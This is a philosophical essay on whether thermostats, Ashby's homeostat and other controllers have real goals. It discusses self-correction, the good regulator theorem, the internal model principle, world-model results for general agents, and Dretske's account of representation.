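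A heater with reversed wiring would produce the same gap, because it also stays off when the switch is closed. The controller could tell the two faults apart by opening the switch. If the room then warmed up, the heater would be working and the controller could reverse its own output.

The candle is harder to detect. The flame keeps the sensor 6 °C too warm, which produces the same readings as an 11 °C day without a candle. A controller with an outdoor thermometer could detect the discrepancy, but after ten minutes it would be only a fifth of a degree. A second indoor thermometer would immediately differ from the first by 6 °C, but the controller could not determine which was wrong. With three, it could use the majority reading, but that would be wrong if candles were heating two of them.

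This method finds a remedy much faster than the homeostat does, but only for faults that an engineer has anticipated. If the family built an extension, the house would warm up more slowly, and a controller still using the old model might report a fault in a working heater. The homeostat coped with the glass fibre without a list of faults.

### Why 68 degrees?

The homeostat and the fault-tolerant controller change how they pursue a target, but they do not check whether the target is right. Chris Argyris, who studied how organisations learn, used a thermostat to illustrate this difference. In his 1991 paper "Teaching Smart People How to Learn", quoted in Kone Consulting's *Double Loop Learning and the Problem With Problem-Solving*, a thermostat that turns on the heat below 68 °F is engaged in single-loop learning. One that could ask "Why am I set at 68 degrees?" and explore whether another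 temperature would heat the room more economically would be engaged in double-loop learning. According to Malhotra (1996), in *Re: double-loop learning*, Argyris had already used the thermostat in 1977, describing it as following the orders in its program.

To determine whether 68 °F (20 °C) is the right setting, the thermostat would need some other standard. One such standard is fuel use. When it is 5 °C outside, holding the room at 18 °C instead of 20 °C takes about 13 per cent less heat, because the heater has to make up a difference of 13 degrees instead of 15. If saving fuel were all that mattered, the best setting would be off. But Argyris's thermostat also has to heat the room, so it needs a measure of how warm is warm enough and a way to weigh warmth against fuel. Someone has to supply these, and one could still ask why this much comfort is worth this much money.

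### Is self-correction the mark of a real goal?

Many people would more readily ascribe a goal to the homeostat than to a thermostat. The homeostat passes the test Perry used to deny that the thermostat was purposive, since it stops using a response that no longer works. It also acts differently when its actions have different effects, though only within the range of its switches.

But the homeostat shares a weakness with the blue-minimising robot. Second-order feedback uses a measure of success to correct what a machine does, but it doesn't correct the measure. Ashby described an ultrastable machine that seeks bright places. If someone puts a red filter in front of its sensor, it will seek red places and avoid green ones. With a green filter, it will do the opposite. It doesn't try to remove the filter, just as the robot doesn't resist the lens.

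The best reason not to dismiss the homeostat as a complicated marble is probably that it has a separate part, a relay, that determines when it moves on. Its builder could have set the relay to close at 20 degrees instead of 45 and left every other connection alone. A branch drifting down a stream also passes through one position after another and stays in the first one where the current can't shift it. But nothing in the branch corresponds to the relay, because only the force of the water dislodges it.

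The regress objection is more general. Suppose a loop has a real goal only if another loop corrects it. The homeostat's relay and switches correct its magnets, but nothing corrects the relay. If the relay's contacts stick open, the magnets will stay at their limits and the switch will never move. Ashby put this practical point in an aphorism: "The fault cannot be in the part responsible for the repair." A third loop could test the relay, but then something would have to test the third loop. A machine has only so many parts, so it seems that one loop must go uncorrected. That loop would have no real goal, and it is hard to see how it could give one to the loops below it.

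People seem to be in the same position. Richard thought that human beings consist of a hierarchy of control systems, in which higher systems set the targets of lower ones, and he supposed that the targets at the top were hard-wired. If having a top loop that nothing corrects ruled out real goals, people would have no real goals.

One way to stop the regress is to have two controllers test and correct each other, so that neither is at the top. But the pair can still fail. A power cut would disable both, and if they disagreed, each would report the other as faulty.

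It is also possible to have a real goal without being able to correct oneself. Ashby retells the case of a seven-year-old girl who had never been able to feel pain. When she was one, her parents noticed that her arm was crooked, and an X-ray showed a fracture and dislocation that she had given no sign of. At the seaside she crawled over rocks until her hands and knees were raw. Several times her mother smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. The girl could not detect these failures of her body, or the absence of the sense that would have revealed them, but nobody would say that she had no goals when she set off across the rocks.

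A defender of self-correction can reply that the difference is one of degree. The girl lacked one way of detecting failure and had many others. If a rock blocked her path, she could see it and go round. Self-correction would then be something that systems have more or less of, depending on which faults they can recover from:

| Fault | Ordinary thermostat | Thermostat on the homeostat's plan | Controller with a model and spare parts | Person living in the house |
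|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater wired backwards | No recovery | Reverses its output | Reverses its output | Calls the electrician |
| Heater dead | No recovery | Keeps reversing its output, without success | Turns on the spare heater | Lights a fire or puts on a coat |
| Candle under the sensor | No recovery | No recovery | Recovers if it has enough other thermometers | Moves the candle |
| Fault in the part that detects failure | Has no such part | No recovery | Recovers if another part tests it | May learn of it from someone else |

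On this reply, self-correction is no longer what makes a goal real, since a thermostat at the bottom of the scale may still have a simple one. But the reply fits the girl's case better than an all-or-nothing rule would. Her parents could teach her to look at her hands after climbing and to keep away from the stove, and sight would then give her some of the protection that pain gives other children.

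## Would a device need to understand what it is doing?

Those lessons would help the girl because she could understand what they were for. A thermostat cannot learn to check on its heater in this way, and some people conclude that it has no goal because it has no idea what it is doing. But understanding what one is doing involves at least three abilities, and a system can have one without the others:

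- *Representing the target.* Some part of the system stands for the state that the system works towards.
- *Representing how its actions bring the target about.* Some part stands for the effects of what the system does, so that it can work out what would happen if it did something else.
- *Representing itself as pursuing the target.* The system registers that it is trying to warm the room, and not only that the room is cold.

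A woman walking to a shop for milk knows what she wants and how to get it, and she can explain what she is doing. A compass needle has no such understanding, because nothing in it stands for north, for the effects of turning or for the needle itself.

The thermostat represents its target in a weak sense. The set point determines which coil positions close the switch, and turning the dial changes the target. But as Dennett argued, the same unit could regulate a water tank, so its set point stands for a warm room only because of how someone has connected it. The thermostat has no representation of itself, but that is a poor reason to deny it a goal, since a hunting woodpecker probably doesn't think of itself as hunting either.

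The harder question is whether a system must represent the effects of its actions. Some theorists have claimed to prove that nothing can regulate well without a model of what it regulates.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known proof is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). Ashby had built the homeostat, and he and Conant thought the theorem showed that the brain must model its environment.

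Suppose a heater has three settings, which raise a room 10, 15 or 20 degrees above the outside temperature, and that three kinds of weather are equally likely. The room then settles at these temperatures:

| Air outside | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C | 30 °C |
| 5 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C |
| 0 °C | 10 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C |

Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. A regulator that chooses low, medium and high in the three kinds of weather always produces 20 °C, so the entropy is zero. If the regulator instead tosses a coin to choose between low and medium whenever it is 10 °C outside, the room is at 20 °C five times in six and at 25 °C otherwise, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits.

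The proof has two steps. First, a regulator that sometimes makes different choices in the same weather, with different results, isn't the best possible one. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the result that is already more common overall. Second, if two settings give the same result, choosing between them at random is an unnecessary complication. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed setting for each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby call it a model because this fixed rule matches each state of the system to an action.

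Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thinks the title and summary of the theorem's original paper may be the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. The theorem's proof assumes that the regulator can see the state of the system directly, so it never has to work anything out. A device that only passed on what it saw would count as a model.

The correspondence can also be trivial, because the regulator may do the same thing in every state, as Harwood (2024) points out in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*. If a cellar stays at 12 °C all year, a heater that is always on keeps the cellar's temperature perfectly predictable and would therefore count as a model of the weather. A predictable, low-entropy temperature isn't necessarily comfortable either. Harwood repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F (177 °C).

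An ordinary thermostat isn't a model of the weather even in this weak sense. When it is 5 °C outside, the heater alternates between 20 minutes on and 20 minutes off, so the weather alone doesn't determine the position of the switch. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the thermostat lets the room drift between 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C and so isn't the best possible regulator.

Conant and Ashby considered regulation primitive if it responds only after an error has occurred. They contrasted it with a cow's response to a stream of ice-cold air. Nerves in the cow's skin detect the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first.

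Wentworth describes conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Suppose a controller takes readings in the afternoon, can store little information, and learns at dusk which job it has that night. If its only job is to heat the pipes when the chance of frost is above 10 per cent, it needs to store one bit. But if it might get any of a hundred jobs, each with its own threshold, it has to store the chance of frost itself. More generally, a regulator that makes the best choices, stores as little as possible and faces a rich enough variety of later tasks must store the probabilities of the system's possible states. A thermostat has one job and one bit of memory, so these conditions don't apply to it.

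### What is inside an ordinary controller?

Richard Kennaway argues in his essay "Without Models" that supposing a controller must contain a model is a basic misunderstanding of control. By a model he means signals inside a system that relate to one another as the corresponding things outside do. Engineers do build controllers with models, such as the one that predicted how fast a room should warm up. But a cruise control can work with a rule as simple as

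output = constant × (target speed − measured speed).

The designer has to know that opening the throttle speeds up the car, and chooses the constant using knowledge of the engine. The finished device contains none of this knowledge. Kennaway also built a simulated walking robot that goes round a hill to reach food. It has only 44 simple controllers of this kind and nothing that represents the ground ahead, but people who watch it think it has planned the route.

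Some readers replied that a thermostat contains at least a small model, because the state of its thermometer corresponds to the temperature of the room. One proposed that a controller has a model of its surroundings if someone who knows the controller's state can describe the surroundings more briefly. If a room is equally likely to be at any of 32 temperatures, knowing the thermometer's reading shortens the description by 5 bits. This definition is very broad, because a compass needle would also have a model of the field around it.

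Kennaway accepted that one could call the bend of the metal strip a trivial model of the temperature. But a thermometer contains the same model and controls nothing. The thermostat controls the temperature because of its switching rule, and he denied that the rule is a model of anything.

The strip meets a modest definition of an internal model, since its states correspond to the room's temperature and the thermostat uses them to control the heater. But those states don't correspond to what the heater does. Even a thermostat with sixty accurate thermometers might contain nothing that represents the fact that closing the switch warms the room.

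Other readers argued that the rule still contains the designer's knowledge. Kennaway answered that this explains how the device came to exist, not how it works. The difference matters if, for example, someone replaces the furnace with a cooling unit. The designer can then revise her opinion about what closing the switch does, but the thermostat has no such opinion.

### A controller that copies the weather

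Some controllers do have to contain a particular kind of model. In 1976, the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a result known as the internal model principle. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes it as control theory's version of Conant and Ashby's idea.

Take a heater that raises the room 4 degrees above the outside temperature for every degree of error:

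heating = 4 × (20 − T).

When it is 5 °C outside, the room settles at 17 °C, where an error of 3 degrees produces 12 degrees of heating. It can't settle at 20 °C, because the error there would be zero and the heater would be off. A stronger response reduces the error, as in the earlier example that settled at 19.85 °C, but never removes it.

An engineer can solve this by adding an integrator, a part that accumulates the error over time. Suppose that every six hours it adds 2.5 degrees of heating for each degree by which the room is too cold, and keeps what it has already added. The room has time to settle between adjustments:

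| Adjustments so far | Heating from the integrator | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 degrees | 17.0 °C |
| 1 | 7.5 degrees | 18.5 °C |
| 2 | 11.25 degrees | 19.25 °C |
| 3 | 13.1 degrees | 19.6 °C |
| Eventually | 15 degrees | 20.0 °C |

The integrator stops changing only when the error is zero. By then it supplies 15 degrees of heating, which offsets the constant loss of heat to the air outside. If the outside temperature fell to 0 °C and stayed there, the integrator would settle at 20 degrees instead. The controller has no outdoor thermometer, but an engineer could work out the outside temperature from the amount stored in the integrator.

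An integrator can hold a constant output when the error is zero, so it can cancel a constant disturbance. It can't fully cancel a disturbance that changes steadily. If the air outside kept cooling by 1 degree between adjustments, the room would stay about 0.4 degrees too cold. Removing that error takes a second integrator, which can produce a steadily rising output. Cancelling a regular daily cycle takes a part that can oscillate once every 24 hours. According to the internal model principle, the controller must be able to reproduce whatever pattern of disturbance it cancels.

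In its classic form, the principle covers linear controllers, in which doubling all the inputs doubles the outputs. They must bring the error to zero, even after small changes in the system they control. A controller without an integrator could bring the error to zero by using an outdoor thermometer to calculate that the room needs 15 degrees of heating, then supplying it. But if the heater became 10 per cent weaker, the room would get only 13.5 degrees of heating and settle at 18.5 °C. A controller with an integrator would keep increasing the heating until the room reached 20 °C.

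The principle does not cover the household thermostat, because it only switches on or off and keeps the temperature within a band. Where the principle does apply, it requires the controller to contain a model of the disturbance, but not of its own actions. If someone connected the integrator to a cooling unit, the room would get colder, the error would grow and the integrator would increase the cooling further.

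### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that applies to every good regulator, but they redefine what it means to have a model. They describe a device and its environment as two machines that affect each other in discrete steps, with no randomness. An observer chooses a set of good states, such as a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. The device is a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which the system never leaves this set. The device doesn't need to sense everything in its environment.

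By the theorem, an observer can always interpret such a device as having beliefs about its environment. Each state of the device corresponds to a set of conditions the environment might be in. These beliefs must change as a reasonable person's would after acting and receiving new readings, although the person may forget some details. The beliefs must also always imply that the goal is met.

We can easily interpret the familiar thermostat as having beliefs about the room's temperature. When its switch is open, it believes that the room is between 19.5 °C and 25 °C. When the switch is closed, it believes that the room is between 19 °C and 20.5 °C. If the room starts in one of these ranges, the heating keeps the beliefs true, at least in weather the heater can cope with.

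The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can interpret the doorstop as permanently believing that the door is in one of the positions where it will hold. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective who rules out suspects as she finds new clues, but they do not offer a measure of how trivial a model is. The theorem therefore shows that an observer can always interpret a regulator as having a model, but not that the model explains how the device works.

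This approach is more useful when the heater dies. The thermostat is no longer a good regulator of its room, but an observer can still interpret it as believing that its house has a working heater. If the switch is closed and the coil has cooled to 10 °C, the reading is impossible on this interpretation. The theory doesn't constrain what the thermostat should believe next, and the switch stays closed. A person in the same position would begin to suspect that the heater is broken.

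### When many goals require a model

The argument for models is stronger when a system can pursue many different goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent given multi-step goals, such as reaching one state and then another. They prove that if the agent is good enough at a wide range of these goals, someone who knows only how it chooses its actions can work out how its environment responds to those actions.

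They offer the agent choices. Suppose a worn ignition button lights a boiler 70 per cent of the time. The agent has to press it ten times, but must first choose whether its goal is to light the boiler at most k times or more than k times. When k is 6, a capable agent should choose "more than 6", which has a probability of about 65 per cent. When k is 7, it should choose "at most 7", which has a probability of about 62 per cent. The point where its choice changes shows that it acts as if the button works about seven times in ten.

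Let P be the true probability that an action has a particular result, n the greatest number of steps in a goal, and δ the agent's maximum shortfall compared with the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is ½ and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.25 for goals of 10 steps and about 0.02 for goals of 1,000 steps. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore contain fairly accurate information about what its actions do.

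The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities don't change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions and requires success at fewer goals, though an agent that acts at random must have a shortfall below one half.

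Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

None of this implies that a thermostat has a model. It can pursue different temperatures, but it can't pursue a sequence of goals or choose between them. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without revealing anything about these probabilities. Having a goal therefore probably doesn't require a model.

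They add that their result shows only that the information is present in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. It doesn't show what the agent knows or that it uses the information to plan, since a system can contain information that doesn't explain its behavior.

### Who connected the strip?

This distinction is central to Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988). The bend of a thermostat's metal strip indicates the temperature and turns on the heater. But Dretske denied that the bend turns on the heater *because* of what it indicates, in the sense that matters for having a reason.

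Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a thermostat turns on a heater, the triggering cause is that the room cooled and the strip bent. The structuring cause explains why the bending strip turns on a heater rather than opening the garage door, which is that an electrician connected it that way. The strip would indicate the temperature just as well if the electrician had connected it to the garage door.

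Learning can make a different connection, without an electrician. Suppose a pigeon gets grain for pecking a key, but only when a light is red. At first it pecks at random. Some state of its brain indicates that the light is red, and pecking in that state brings grain, so the state gradually comes to control the pecking. It does so because it indicated when pecking would bring grain. For Dretske, this is how a representation can become a reason for what an animal does.

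A compass needle fails more simply, because its position indicates the direction of the magnetic field but controls nothing else in the compass. A sailor may turn the ship because of what the needle indicates, but the reason for turning is the sailor's.

One might object that the electrician chose the strip because it indicates temperature, so what it indicates does explain the connection. Dretske can reply that it does so only through the electrician's beliefs. If he had mistaken a strip that responds to humidity for one that responds to temperature, he would have connected it in the same way. The pigeon's learning, by contrast, depended on the light itself, and the connection would not have formed if the red light had been unrelated to the grain.

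Instinct is a more serious difficulty. Evolution may have connected an animal's senses to its movements because of what those senses indicated to its ancestors. Dretske thought this explains why animals with such connections exist, but not why a particular animal has them, so he did not count what the senses indicate as the animal's own reason for moving. But it seems arbitrary to say that a bird chasing its first insect by instinct has no reason of its own, while a bird that learned the same movements does.

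The account also explains present behaviour by what a state indicated in the past. Suppose the experimenter moves the pigeon to a cage where the red light no longer means grain. The pigeon will at first peck as it did before, so what its brain state indicates now appears to make no difference at that stage. If the grain doesn't come, it will eventually stop, so the connection between its brain state and pecking still depends on whether the light is a good sign of grain. The connection in a thermostat doesn't depend on anything similar.

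This suggests that the important difference is whether the device can learn, not whether an electrician wired it. A thermostat might have one strip in the living room and another in the garage, try each in turn, and keep the one that better predicted when people complained of the cold. If it kept the living-room strip, the fact that this strip indicates the living room's temperature would help explain why it controls the heater. An engineer would have chosen complaints as the measure of success, but the pigeon didn't choose its measure either, since evolution gave it its appetite for grain.

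### Pursuing a goal and repairing the pursuit

Taylor's account gives a reason to think that some understanding is necessary, because it holds that purpose requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. A thermostat wired backwards keeps its switch open while the room overheats. Something that really wanted the room at 20 °C would presumably stop doing what prevents it.

A thermostat can defeat its own purpose, but so can a person who misunderstands the situation. A man who pulls harder and harder on a door marked "push" still wants to get through. Unlike the thermostat, he has an idea of what his action does, though a mistaken one. This difference matters a great deal if we are asking whether the thermostat *wants* a warm room in the same sense that the man wants to open the door. Searle was right to think that ordinary talk of what thermostats perceive doesn't settle that question.

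Understanding matters less if a goal is only a target that guides what a system does. A thermostat can compare the temperature with its set point and respond to the difference without representing why its response works. If having a goal required a system to represent the effects of its actions, many simple organisms would also be ruled out. A bacterium can swim towards food by changing direction more often when conditions get worse. It doesn't need a map of the water or an understanding of how swimming works, and it is hard to see what either would add to the claim that it is heading for food.

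Understanding matters more when the usual method stops working. A system that represents only its target can register that the room is cold. If it also represents the effects of its actions, it can work out that closing the switch should have warmed the room by now, and look for another source of heat. The homeostat made some repairs without this kind of understanding, but only by slow trial and error.

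Representing oneself as pursuing the target helps with another kind of fault. The shivering woman has to consider that her way of checking the temperature may be wrong before she can think of moving the candle. She can also ask whether her target is worth the fuel, which a device can't do if it can't treat its target as something it might give up.

These abilities are useful because they let her pursue warmth in more ways and abandon the ways that fail. She wanted to be warm before she noticed anything wrong with the thermometer, so the abilities don't create the pursuit.
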